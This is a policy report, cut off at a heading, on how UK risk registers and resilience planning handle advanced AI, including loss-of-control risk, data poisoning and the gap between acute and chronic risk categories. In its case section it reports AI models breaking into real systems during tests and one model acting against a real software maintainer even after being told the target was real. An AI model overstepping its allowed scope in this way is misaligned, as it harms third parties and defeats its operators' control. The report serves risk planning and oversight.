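# Advanced AI in national risk registers and resilience frameworks

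## How a national risk register is meant to lead to preparation

A national risk register is a government's list of the emergencies it considers serious and plausible enough to prepare for, such as floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and power cuts. The United Kingdom publishes its list as the National Risk Register (NRR), which has mentioned artificial intelligence since 2023. Listing a risk doesn't protect anyone by itself, but it is supposed to start a process in which officials describe the emergency in enough detail to plan for it, a department takes responsibility, planners write down what they would do, and everyone involved rehearses the plan and fixes what went wrong. How far a risk has moved through this process is a better guide to preparation than its presence on the list.

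### The public register and the classified assessment

The NRR is based on a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which covers the most serious acute risks to the UK and its interests overseas. An acute risk is a discrete event that may need an emergency response. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, produces the NSRA, and all departments collectively agree it, according to the UK Government's crisis management manual, *The Amber Book* (2025). Officials and local emergency planners work from the classified version. The *National Risk Register* (2025) is for a wider group of emergency practitioners, businesses, voluntary groups and academics, but not the general public, who get separate advice on a website called Prepare.

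The UK Government published the current edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July 2026. It contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Chronic risks are slow-moving problems, such as climate change, that erode the economy or security over years. The government covers these separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis* (CRA), first published in July 2025.

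The UK Government's Resilience Action Plan (2025) describes a policy of publishing material from the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) by default, except in a small number of highly sensitive areas. Officials also revise the NSRA several times a year, so the public National Risk Register can lag behind it. An omission from the register is therefore only weak evidence that the government has not considered the issue.

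The NSRA also does not aim to be complete. Very different emergencies can have similar effects. For example, a storm, a cyber attack and an equipment fault can all cut off electricity. Planners call these shared effects common consequences, and they choose risks for the NSRA partly to represent the full range of them. The government then maintains general response capabilities, such as evacuating people or restoring telecommunications, that can be used whatever the cause. Each capability has a lead department. The government may therefore be partly prepared for an emergency that is not listed, if its effects are familiar.

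### The Civil Contingencies Act, local forums and COBR

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 provides the legal framework. It defines an emergency as an event or situation that causes or may cause serious damage to human welfare, to the environment or, through war or terrorism, to the security of the UK. Because of the words "may cause", the definition covers threats that have not yet done any harm. Emergency services, local authorities and NHS bodies are Category 1 responders and have the full set of civil protection duties. Utilities and transport companies are among the Category 2 responders, who must co-operate and share information. The Act also provides powers to make emergency regulations in the most serious cases. The government is reviewing the Act and expects to report in March 2027.

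Local responders plan together in local resilience forums. England has 38 and Wales has four, and Scotland and Northern Ireland have equivalents. Each area has a community risk register that adapts the national assessment of risk to local conditions. Lincolnshire's forum, for instance, gives priority to North Sea surges, while Derbyshire's is concerned about wildfire in the Peak District and reservoir safety.

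Most emergencies are handled at this local level. If one goes further, the lead government department for that risk co-ordinates the national response. For the most serious emergencies, the government uses COBR, its central crisis machinery, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The Prime Minister's Office decides whether to activate COBR, on advice from the Cabinet Office and the lead department. The UK Government's Amber Book lists indicative triggers for activation, including a rare or unique event that "differs substantially from existing planning assumptions". Ministers could therefore convene COBR for an AI emergency that no planner had foreseen. They would have a working structure for making decisions, but would have to improvise any specialist plans and equipment they needed.

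### From listing to lessons

Lead departments are responsible for watching their own fields for new risks. An older NSRA method paper, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), sets out how a risk got into the assessment. It had to count as a civil emergency under the Act or otherwise pose a serious threat to national security. It also needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year or, for an attack, credible evidence that somebody had the intent and the capability and that the UK was vulnerable. A cross-government steering group considered each proposal, looking in particular at whether the scenario had consequences that no existing entry covered. Proposals that fell short stayed "under review", and a lack of evidence to assess them was one accepted reason for leaving them there. The criteria may have changed since, but holding risks back for lack of evidence affects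 new technologies most, because there tends to be little evidence about their risks before the first accident.

Once a risk is included, its owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. The method paper required the scenario to be based on intelligence, data, precedent or something similar. The owner also scores the scenario for likelihood and impact, and expert panels challenge the result.

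Each scenario describes one event, but planners need numbers that apply across many. These planning assumptions cover how many casualties to expect, how long services might be down and how many people might need shelter. The government shares its National Resilience Planning Assumptions with local forums and measures itself against them in an internal exercise, the National Capabilities Assessment. The 2026 round reviewed 23 response capabilities and was the first to include a dedicated team to criticise the findings, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the first yearly progress report on the plan.

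The department that owns a risk also assesses it. The Cabinet Office designates the lead department, usually the one that already makes policy in the field. In *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023), the UK Government sets out who leads on assessment, on preparation and response, and on recovery for each type of emergency. The lead department must write and test plans, and its Secretary of State answers to Parliament for how well it does so.

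The UK Government states in its Resilience Action Plan that it plans for every risk in the NSRA through the lead department, though not necessarily in a separate document for each. Under the older method, the highest-scoring risks were likely to get specific plans, and officials could cover many of the others with generic plans for common consequences. The government plans most fully for what it calls whole-system risks, which would disrupt every part of society at once. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, it reported that the Cabinet Office now co-leads each of these with the department concerned. In a national power outage, the energy department would work with the system operator to restore supply, other departments would deal with the effects on hospitals or schools, and the Cabinet Office would send an emergency alert telling people to tune in to Radio 2 and Radio 4.

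Exercises range from tabletop discussions to full simulations. The government has promised a national exercise every year. The 2025 exercise, PEGASUS, rehearsed the response to a pandemic over three core days with UK departments, the devolved governments and local resilience forums. Its initial findings informed a Pandemic Preparedness Strategy in March 2026, and the Cabinet Office planned a full report for that winter. The last step is to act on the lessons, which is easily confused with recording them. The government publishes a digest of lessons from exercises and real emergencies, but they improve preparation only if someone changes a plan, a budget or a scenario in response.

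Each step should leave a trace, in public or inside government.

| Step | What would show that it has happened | Where the evidence usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | An entry for the risk in its own right; a passing reference under another risk counts for less | NRR, or the classified NSRA |
| Scenario | A described event with a scale and a duration, scored for likelihood and impact | Summary in the NRR, detail in the NSRA |
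| Planning assumptions | Quantities that plans must meet, drawn from the scenario | Within government and with local responders |
| Owner | A named department for assessment, response and recovery | Public list, minus a few security-sensitive risks |
| Response plan | A document with triggers, roles and first actions, or a decision to rely on named general capabilities | Mostly internal, sometimes described in public |
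| Exercise | A dated rehearsal with a scenario and participants | Announcements and post-exercise reports, some of them restricted |
| Lessons acted on | A later change to a plan, scenario, budget or law that somebody can trace to the exercise or incident | Strategies, progress reports and revised plans |

Departments don't publish most of their plans and planning assumptions, so finding none is only weak evidence that they don't exist. The government does normally name its lead departments and announce its big national exercises, so the lack of a public record of either is stronger evidence, though still not conclusive.

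### River flooding through the steps

River flooding has its own entry in the register. The UK Government's guide to the 2026 edition describes a two-week flood in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications lost for several weeks. It rates the impact as "significant" and the likelihood as 1 to 5 per cent over five years. Planners can use those durations to estimate how much shelter or backup power an area might need. In England, the environment department, Defra, is responsible for assessment, preparation and response, and the housing department for recovery; the devolved governments lead elsewhere. The Cabinet Office's *Fluvial flooding* entry, from the 2023 register, refers to fixed and temporary defences, warning systems, and local and national response arrangements. The Resilience Action Plan commits £4.2 billion over three years from April 2026 to flood and coastal erosion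 resilience in England. The Cabinet Office's 2026 progress report includes an assessment of local forums' flood response capabilities and seven meetings of a national floods taskforce, but names no flood exercise. Real floods also test some of these arrangements. In January 2025, for example, the authorities used emergency alerts to help evacuate people along the River Soar. Even for this familiar hazard, the public record contains more about responsibilities and spending than about exercises or which lessons changed which plans.

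### Four kinds of AI risk

Advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, could cause several types of emergency, unlike a river, for which planners mainly prepare for flooding. It helps to separate four kinds of risk, although one incident can involve more than one kind. For example, if a criminal uses an AI system to attack a company and then cannot stop it, the incident involves both misuse and loss of control.

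Deliberate misuse is the kind of AI risk that best fits the existing planning system. People use AI to do harm they might have attempted anyway, but faster or with less skill. The UK Government's guide gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can help to automate and make possible for less expert attackers. The Resilience Action Plan also counts AI-enabled scientific tools among the technologies changing biological threats. Cyber attacks and disease outbreaks already have scenarios and lead departments, so planners mainly have to judge whether AI makes those scenarios too mild.

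Malfunction means that a system fails at the job its operators gave it. An AI tool might give hospitals bad advice, or many services that depend on the same model might stop together when it breaks. The closest listed risk is "digital resilience failure", a new entry in 2026 that builds on lessons from the global IT outage of July 2024. Planners know roughly what such an outage looks like, but they have less experience of a system that stays online and makes errors that are hard to notice.

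In a loss of control, AI systems act outside human oversight, and regaining control is very difficult or impossible. The system may be working well technically while pursuing a goal that nobody authorised, and it may be hard to switch off. Scenario writers have no past national emergency to use as a precedent. General emergency response capabilities could deal with some of the effects, such as a power cut, but would not by themselves help anyone find and stop the system causing them.

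Social and economic harm can build slowly, without a single moment of crisis. The Cabinet Office's 2026 progress report refers to overlapping risks to the economy, jobs and social trust, and to realistic fake images and recordings that spread false news. The government classes these as chronic risks, to be handled mainly through ordinary policy. The Amber Book does not give chronic risks a lead department, on the grounds that they cut across too many fields.

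## What UK documents have said about AI since 2023

In the three years after AI appeared in the August 2023 register, the government published a four-page assessment of it as a chronic risk and began requiring departments to consider AI when updating their assessments of other emergencies. But the risks it has announced adding to the register do not include a separate AI emergency, and its assessment of AI does not mention loss of control.

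### The Resilience Framework and the 2023 register

In December 2022 the UK Government published its Resilience Framework, a plan to improve emergency preparation by 2030. The foreword and introduction list "rapid technological change" among several pressures, including geopolitics and climate change, but do not name AI. The framework is relevant here mainly because it announced a change to the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), which then covered both acute and chronic risks. The government said it would separate the two more clearly because they need different planning and one process does not measure both equally well. It also promised Parliament a yearly statement on risk and resilience.

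By August 2023 the government had removed chronic risks from both the NSRA and the public register, so that emergency planners would have a list of events they might have to respond to. It was still setting up a separate process for chronic risks. The 2023 register, the first based directly on the NSRA, contained 89 risks, from earthquakes to the insolvency of companies that supply public services.

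The 2023 register mentions AI in three places, all outside the list of risks. In the foreword, Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, named AI as a technology that brings both opportunities and risks. A paragraph on chronic risks says advances in AI have "a number of implications spanning chronic and acute risks". Its two examples are more harmful misinformation and disinformation and, if the country handles AI badly, a loss of economic competitiveness. Both would normally build up slowly. The paragraph gives no example of a sudden AI emergency, so a planner could not tell from it which acute risks AI affects.

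The longest passage is a box on AI, next to similar boxes on climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime. Most of it is about policy. It mentions the 2021 National AI Strategy, the plan to host the first global summit on AI safety, and the Foundation Models Taskforce, a government team working on the most capable systems. It also repeats a commitment from a 2023 white paper to set up a central function to identify and monitor AI risks. The government wrote only that AI posed a range of risks and that its "transformative impact" was uncertain. The neighbouring boxes are more specific. The one on antimicrobial resistance estimates 7,600 deaths a year in the UK, and the one on organised crime gives a cost of at least £37 billion a year.

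Officials finished the underlying NSRA in autumn 2022, but the AI box refers to decisions made in 2023, so at least part of the box can't come from that assessment. The box is better read as a statement of policy, whereas the register's entries on floods and cyber attacks are public summaries of a classified assessment.

AI has no scored entry in the 2023 register, although people often say it does. The government plots its risks on a matrix of likelihood against impact. The 2023 matrix has 63 numbered items, some with several variants, and AI is not one of them. AI also has no entry in the chapter of risk summaries, which describes the scenario for each risk and the capabilities needed to respond. The confusion may have arisen because the discussion of chronic risks comes straight after the matrix.

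Later that year, the UK Government's (2023) update on the Resilience Framework described AI as a present problem. Dowden's foreword lists "early examples of artificial intelligence being misused" among the difficulties of the past year, alongside the war in Ukraine, more cyber attacks and extreme weather. It gives no details of the misuse. The update also lists incidents that the government responded to in 2023, none of which it attributes to AI. They include a fault in the 999 system, the evacuation of more than 2,000 people from Sudan and a failure of the air traffic control system.

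The update also says that chronic risks such as climate change and AI can make acute risks worse, an idea the government later turned into a rule for departments. By the time of the update, officials had identified a number of chronic risks, and the government promised more detail in 2024. It published the list in January 2025 and the assessments in July 2025.

### The 2025 register and the Resilience Action Plan

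The January 2025 register covers AI in less detail than the 2023 edition. The UK Government kept the sentence about "chronic and acute risks" word for word, with the same two examples, but dropped the 2023 edition's box. The foreword discusses the global IT outage of July 2024 but not AI. A table of key changes since 2023 includes revised scenarios for cyber attacks on health and social care and on transport. The table does not give reasons for the revisions, so it is unclear whether AI played a part.

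The new element was a table of 26 chronic risks, produced by the separate process. "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)" is one of five risks listed under technology and cyber security. This gave AI a firmer status than in 2023, when the government described it only as a risk it was examining. But the table only names the risks, and the analysis behind it was still classified.

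The Resilience Action Plan followed in July 2025. It is a plan for strengthening the whole system, so there is little reason for it to go through risks one by one. Its point about AI-enabled scientific tools and biological threats is a reason for planners to revise an existing risk, but not to plan for AI as a separate emergency.

### The AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis

The AI entry in the CRA, published the same month, is the fullest account of AI in the UK's public risk assessments. It defines AI as machines performing cognitive functions such as learning, reasoning and making decisions. It focuses on frontier AI, meaning highly capable models that can do a wide range of tasks, but notes that many of the risks apply more broadly. It also names the main lasting problems: AI may advance faster than safety measures, people may misuse it, and it may disrupt society and the economy.

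The evidence section describes many problems in about a page. AI systems can make unfair decisions because of biases in their training data. Attackers can "poison" that data to distort what a system produces. Criminals can use AI for fraud and to make child sexual abuse material, and hostile groups can use it for disinformation and cyber attacks. The entry also discusses privacy, copyright, energy use, global inequality, and the possibility that automation will reduce income tax revenue by leaving fewer people in work. The government does not rank these problems, so it is unclear whether it is more concerned about bioweapons or copyright.

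Some of the evidence was already old when the entry came out. Its examples of what AI can do (generating content, passing exams and making images from written prompts) come from a 2023 Government Office for Science paper. The entry does not discuss AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. This is a significant gap for emergency planning, because an agent can do damage through its own actions as well as through the advice or content it gives people.

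The government then gives three examples of vulnerabilities. Biased data could make AI especially harmful to vulnerable groups, and jobs with repetitive tasks in fields such as finance and insurance are easy to automate. Progress in AI may also increase the risk of cyber attacks and allow new attackers to carry them out, which is the only one of the three examples that suggests a sudden national emergency.

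There are also three examples of mitigations:

- The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced systems and advises on their risks.
- The NHS AI Lab brings together government, health and care providers, academics and technology companies.
- The Laboratory for AI Security Research, announced in 2024, is a partnership with universities, intelligence agencies and industry that aims to improve cyber resilience.

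All three are about research, testing or co-operation. None is an arrangement for responding to an AI incident, partly because chronic risks are meant to be handled through policy. The list is also not a reliable guide to what the government is doing now, because the CRA's method section says its mitigations are examples and "may not represent current government policy".

In the short term, the government expects that AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust of government and the media. It also expects that easier access to AI, particularly open-source models, will help less sophisticated attackers. For the longer term, it is unsure how many jobs AI will displace or create, and it raises the possibility of an arms race that would make international agreement on misuse harder to reach.

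The entry ends with a diagram that connects AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic, such as organised crime and the dominance of large technology companies. The two acute risks are a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack, because "frontier AI may be used to design bioweapons", and a cyber attack, because AI could help to organise more sophisticated ones. The acute connections are more useful to emergency planners than the 2023 examples, because both risks already have entries in the register. But each connection is described in a single sentence, with no estimate of how much AI changes the likelihood or the damage.

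The entry does not mention loss of control. It comes closest in a remark about AI outpacing safety measures and a reference to the National Security Strategy for "serious and novel security risks". The specific dangers it describes are misuse by people, corruption by bad data, and the effects of ordinary use on jobs, markets and public trust. None of these covers a system that pursues a goal nobody authorised. The omission is notable because the assessment focuses on the most capable models, which are the most likely to cause this problem.

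The CRA also has no likelihood or impact scores. The government considers the usual probability-based methods less effective for systemic, long-lasting risks. Officials instead used published research, workshops about possible futures, and maps of how risks affect one another. This may suit the subject, but it means the AI entry contains no reasonable worst-case scenario for planners to use.

One short scenario involving AI appears elsewhere in the document, in advice for organisations that want to run their own workshops. In it, advances in AI-designed ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until they pay) lead to more frequent and more severe attacks. Firms try to hire more cyber security staff, but there aren't enough skilled people and many firms remain exposed. The scenario is a reasonable exercise for a business, but it gives no scale or duration for the attacks, so an emergency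 planner could not use it to estimate how many hospitals might lose their systems or for how long.

### The February 2026 answer on loss of control

On 20 February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the Cabinet Office whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios for loss of control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied in writing five days later but did not say whether it would (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

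Jarvis began by saying that the government keeps all the risks in the register under review, to make sure they are the most appropriate scenarios for emergency preparation. This is standard wording, and Jarvis (2025) had used the same sentence a few months earlier, in *Climate Change*, to answer a question about climate tipping points. It is therefore very weak evidence of the government's intentions on AI.

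The rest of the answer refers to three documents. Jarvis said the first, the 2025 register, treats AI as a chronic risk. That matches the register's table but omits its statement that AI's implications also span acute risks. The AI entry in the second, the CRA, does not cover loss of control. The third is an AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Jarvis said includes loss-of-control scenarios.

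So by February 2026 officials had written down some version of this emergency. The answer does not settle whether the NSRA also contained one. It is some evidence that the NSRA did not, because a minister might have been expected to mention it, but ministers have good reason not to discuss a classified document.

### The 2026 register and its guide

The UK Government published the next edition of the register in July 2026. It covers 95 risks, including linked scenarios, compared with 89 in each of the previous two editions.

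The guide that accompanies the register has a passage on "technology and AI". In it, the UK Government mainly argues that technological progress has left the country dependent on systems with weaknesses. The government responded by adding a digital resilience failure, a cyber attack on data infrastructure and a disruption to data infrastructure to the register. It says it "continues to monitor" how AI affects the risks already in the register, such as cyber attacks.

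In its announcement, carried by Defence Online (2026), the government said AI is making cyber attacks more sophisticated and widespread. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that Darren Jones, Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, told Parliament that AI gives criminals new ways to carry out these attacks and also offers "huge opportunities for our economy and security".

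A less prominent sentence in the guide may affect planning more. Whenever the government updates the NSRA or the register, the owner of each risk must now provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, "manifest in, interact with and exacerbate acute events". The department that owns the risk of a biological attack, for example, should have to show how AI affects that risk. If departments do this well, AI could change many scenarios even if it never has its own entry.

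The rule has two weaknesses. First, the guide does not define sufficient evidence, so one department could commission a serious study while another writes a paragraph. Second, the rule starts from risks that are already listed. Departments therefore have a reason to ask whether AI could make a power cut more likely, but nobody has to consider an emergency that begins with an AI system unless it resembles a listed risk.

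#### How many risks the government added

The announcement refers to seven new risks. The guide and Infosecurity Magazine between them name eight.

| New risk | In the guide | In Infosecurity Magazine |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | Yes | Yes |
| Digital resilience failure | Yes | Yes |
| Interference in democratic processes | Yes | Yes |
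| Disruption to data infrastructure | Yes | No |
| Disruption to the criminal justice system | Yes | No |
| Accidental damage to the gas transmission network | Yes | No |
| Cyber attack on police systems | No | Yes |

The totals are consistent with seven additions. Defence Online also reports that the government removed the risk of disruption to Russian gas supplies, and taking one from the previous 89 and adding seven gives 95, provided that the two editions count risks in the same way. If so, one of the eight is probably not a separate addition. The guide doesn't explain the difference, but the government may, for example, treat the attack on police systems as part of the criminal justice risk or count the two data infrastructure risks as one.

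Whichever count is correct, none of the eight is a standalone AI risk, but AI could plausibly contribute to several of them. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the entry on democratic interference as covering "deterioration of the online information space", and the CRA describes how people can use AI to create convincing misinformation. A digital resilience failure could begin with a fault in a widely used AI system.

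Infosecurity Magazine reports that the new risks of cyber attacks on data, water and police systems each have a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent and a "moderate" impact, with up to 200 deaths and 400 casualties. The death and casualty figures match the general band for an impact score of three, which the government published in the 2023 and 2025 registers, and are not estimates for these attacks. The overall impact score combines several kinds of harm, so an attack can count as moderate because it disrupts essential services, even if it kills few people.

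The magazine gives a digital outage a likelihood from 1 per cent to over 25 per cent and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. The guide plots the same risk at a single point, with a "significant" impact and a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent over five years. The magazine's wider ranges are probably the government's allowance for uncertainty, which earlier registers showed as lines extending from each point.

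#### The July 2026 progress report

The UK Government (2026) published its progress report on the Resilience Action Plan in the same month. The foreword describes "dynamically updating our range of risk products" and presents the new register as a result of that work. The report's concerns about jobs and social trust fall under chronic risks. For acute risks, the guide's new rule, also from that month, matters more than the report.

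### What classification hides

In the 2023 register, the UK Government cited national security and commercial confidentiality as its reasons for withholding information. Both could easily apply to AI, since some of the most serious scenarios involve weapons and private companies own most of the leading systems. The 2026 guide likewise says that some highly sensitive areas are "not published or individually listed", though this refers to conflict and global instability, not AI.

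The register also loses detail because officials group some of the most sensitive risks on the matrix and plot the average of their scores. Cyber attacks on infrastructure, for example, share one point, although the 2023 register has separate summaries for attacks on gas, electricity, nuclear sites and fuel supplies. If AI raised the likelihood score of one scenario in a group of ten by a full point, the average would rise by only a tenth of a point.

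Cyber attack is the acute risk that the government most often connects with AI. The combined point for cyber attacks was in the same box in 2023, 2025 and 2026, the one for moderate impact and a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent over two years. The public matrix doesn't show why. AI may have made little difference to the worst plausible attacks, or better defences may have kept pace with it. Averaging may also have hidden an increase, as may the width of the band, since a risk could become almost five times as likely without leaving it.

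The UK Government can also publish work long after doing it. Officials had identified the main chronic risks by December 2023, but they published the list only thirteen months later and the assessments six months after that. The CRA lists 26 risks but contains only 25 assessments, because the government was still reviewing its analysis of end-to-end encryption, which stops anyone except the sender and recipient from reading a message. The government disclosed that omission, but a reader would have no similar way to notice an unpublished AI scenario in the NSRA.

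Emergency planners work from the classified NSRA, and the government planned tailored versions of the CRA for policymakers. Some planners and policymakers may therefore already have material on AI emergencies that has not been published.

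## Whether AI is treated as an emergency or a long-term trend

Officials who assess a new risk first have to decide whether it is acute or chronic. Each kind has its own process, and only the process for acute risks is designed to produce an emergency plan. The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk. That fits some of the harm AI could do, such as a slow loss of jobs, but fits other cases poorly, including some of the incidents of 2026.

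### The official criteria

In its guide to the 2026 register, the UK Government describes acute risks as time-bound events that need a sudden emergency response, and chronic risks as continuous challenges that do gradual harm over many years. It gives "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk.

These definitions test both how the harm arrives and what the government has to do, and the two tests usually agree. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) describes chronic risks as appearing over a longer period "generally, but not always", and says the government deals with them by changing strategy, operations or policy. The type of response seems to matter more than the duration. A pandemic can strain hospitals for several years, but the government still treats it as acute because people have to act quickly when it starts. An AI emergency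 that lasted for months could also count as acute.

The government lists some subjects as both chronic and acute risks. For example, changes in the nature of terrorism are a chronic risk, while a terrorist attack is an acute one. Cyber security and animal disease also appear in both categories, with a major outbreak of foot and mouth disease counted as acute. The government could therefore keep its chronic entry on AI and add an acute one without changing its criteria.

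For acute risks, officials also estimate the chance of a scenario happening within five years, or within two if somebody would have to cause it deliberately. An emergency that experts expected in ten years' time would therefore get a low score, however severe it was. The period used to be two years for every risk. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre in Cambridge, argued in *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* that the government should extend it "well beyond two years" to capture extreme risks. The government later extended it to five years, but only for accidents and natural hazards.

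### What each label triggers

According to the Cabinet Office, the lead department for an acute risk has to assess it and make sure planning, response and recovery arrangements are in place. The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including deaths and environmental damage.

Listing a risk as chronic leads to a discussion of possible futures instead of an emergency plan. The UK Government's CRA suggests that organisations hold similar discussions in workshops. Participants choose several chronic risks, write short scenarios that combine them, follow the consequences for up to 20 years and pick their three most important responses. This could help a company or a policy team think ahead, but nobody is obliged to hold the workshop or act on the results.

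| | Acute entry | Chronic entry |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | A reasonable worst-case scenario | A summary of evidence and possible futures |
| Score | Likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5 | None |
| Period covered | Two years for malicious risks, five for others | Short-term trends and longer-term uncertainties |
| Measures | The capabilities a response would need, and a duty to plan | Examples of mitigations |
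| Responsibility | A lead department | No lead department |
| Updates | As often as the evidence requires | A new edition planned before the end of this Parliament |

The publication schedule in the last row is a particular problem for AI. The CRA reports that the computing resources used to train AI models double every three to four months, a rate that would multiply them by 8 to 16 in a year. The current Parliament could last until 2029, so the next edition could come four years after the first. The government can update other policies in the meantime, but the official description of the risk may be badly out of date for much of that time.

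Some critics thought the system handled long-term risks poorly even before the government separated them from the register. In the House of Lords debate *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), Lord Clement-Jones, who had sat on the committee behind the report, called the system "completely deficient in assessing and planning for chronic or long-term risks" and said it was biased against unlikely events with a high impact. The CRA partly answers this criticism by giving the government a method for assessing chronic risks, but it does less about planning for them.

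### How the bridging rule works

The 2026 guide connects the two processes by requiring the owners of acute risks to show how chronic risks manifest in, interact with and exacerbate emergencies. These three effects differ slightly, as in the case of a cyber attack on a water company, one of the risks added in 2026. AI would manifest in the attack if the attackers used it to find a way into the company's systems. It would interact with the attack if the company relied on AI to monitor its network and the attackers disabled or deceived that tool. It would exacerbate the emergency if people used AI to spread convincing false warnings about which water was safe to drink. A department that considered these possibilities might include a longer outage in its scenario, or a greater need for public communication.

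The guide's evidence on climate change is more useful for planning than its evidence on AI. It gives an estimate that 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding and that climate change could raise this to 8 million by 2050. The owner of the flood risk can plan with those numbers. For AI and cyber attacks, the guide offers only the general point that automation makes attacks faster and easier to launch. A department can't use this to calculate how many more attacks to expect or how much longer they might last.

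The rule also refers to chronic risks as the CRA describes them. The CRA leaves out loss of control, so a department could follow the rule fully without ever considering that risk.

### Four cases

#### AI-enabled cyber attack

A cyber attack on a hospital or power network is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, whether or not the attackers use AI. The government has evidence that AI is changing this threat quickly. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in November 2026 that the country faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the agency blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations with old weaknesses that AI can find and exploit. Officials assess malicious risks over the same two-year period, so the warning falls within the scope of the acute register.

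In April 2026 the government had also written an open letter to business leaders. According to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, the AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Mythos model was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before, and that the capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. At the faster rate, capabilities would double six times over a two-year assessment period instead of three. An assessment from even a year ago is therefore probably a poor guide to the next two years, although a doubling in measured capability doesn't mean twice as many successful attacks, since defenders use AI too.

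The bridging rule suits cyber attacks that use AI well. The departments that own cyber risks can update their existing scenarios, and a separate entry would probably duplicate them. A separate entry would also be hard to apply, because responders may not know for some time whether the attackers used AI.

The rule works less well for attacks on several sectors at once, which AI could make easier by reducing the skilled labour each attack needs. *Are we ready?*, published by the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in November 2026, criticised existing plans because they address single emergencies but neglect ones that happen together or trigger each other. The register does include eight linked scenarios, but if each department considers only how AI affects its own risk, none may plan for a shortage of the cyber specialists they all expect to call on.

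#### AI agents that entered real systems during tests

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed break-ins by their models during tests.

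In a separate incident, during a test by the government's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model acted against a real software project and its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. This suggests that the behaviour was not simply due to a misunderstanding about the test. However, the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so the result is weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. Newer models attacked less often, although their outputs more often stated that they were being tested.

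These incidents are better understood as near misses, small events that show how a larger one might begin. They were discrete events, but far too small to be national emergencies, since even the lowest impact score in the register starts at one death or at costs in the millions of pounds. They don't look like a chronic risk either, because they caused no gradual damage.

The existing acute entries don't fit these incidents much better. Officials judge the likelihood of a cyber attack from the attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of their targets, but in these tests no person intended to attack the organisations affected. The entry for digital resilience failure covers accidents, but it draws on a global outage in which computers stopped working, whereas the problem here came from agents that were working. A department could interpret either entry broadly enough to cover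 a larger version of these incidents, but the bridging rule doesn't clearly require it to.

#### The PHP security emergency

An estimated 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, SC Media UK had reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers, but no mass exploitation.

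This was an acute event by the first test, because it was sudden and people had to respond within days. The hazard was a pair of mistakes in ordinary software, and AI helped the defenders by finding them, so this was not an AI emergency in the same sense as the test incidents. But AI also made the situation more urgent, because defenders had to assume that attackers could quickly turn news of a flaw into a working attack.

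A planner could include this without a separate AI entry by assuming less warning time in existing cyber and digital outage scenarios. Those scenarios should also allow for organisations restricting services on purpose, since precautions caused the main disruption.

#### Gradual dependence on AI

The chronic label fits gradual dependence best. Suppose hospitals, banks and councils hand more of their work to AI systems each year and lose the staff who know how to do it without AI. A minister would at no point need to convene COBR. The useful responses are ordinary policies, such as rules on buying technology, staff training and support for alternative suppliers.

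But dependence also affects how bad a sudden failure would be. The CRA warns that large technology companies tend to own the most advanced AI tools, which concentrates power further. It also considers a future in which dominant companies threaten to leave unless governments give them lower taxes and less regulation. If a supplier withdrew a widely used system overnight, chronic dependence on it would become an acute emergency.

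In a letter published in *Calling for changes to the national risk register* (Berry, 2026), Berry and fellow MPs Clive Lewis, Victoria Collins and Ben Lake asked for risks from the UK's lack of "digital sovereignty" to be added to the main register. By the official criteria, dependence on foreign technology belongs in the CRA, but the register could include a scenario in which a foreign supplier suddenly stops providing a critical service. The bridging rule should also help if the owners of outage risks ask how many organisations still have a manual alternative.

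### The case for a separate acute entry

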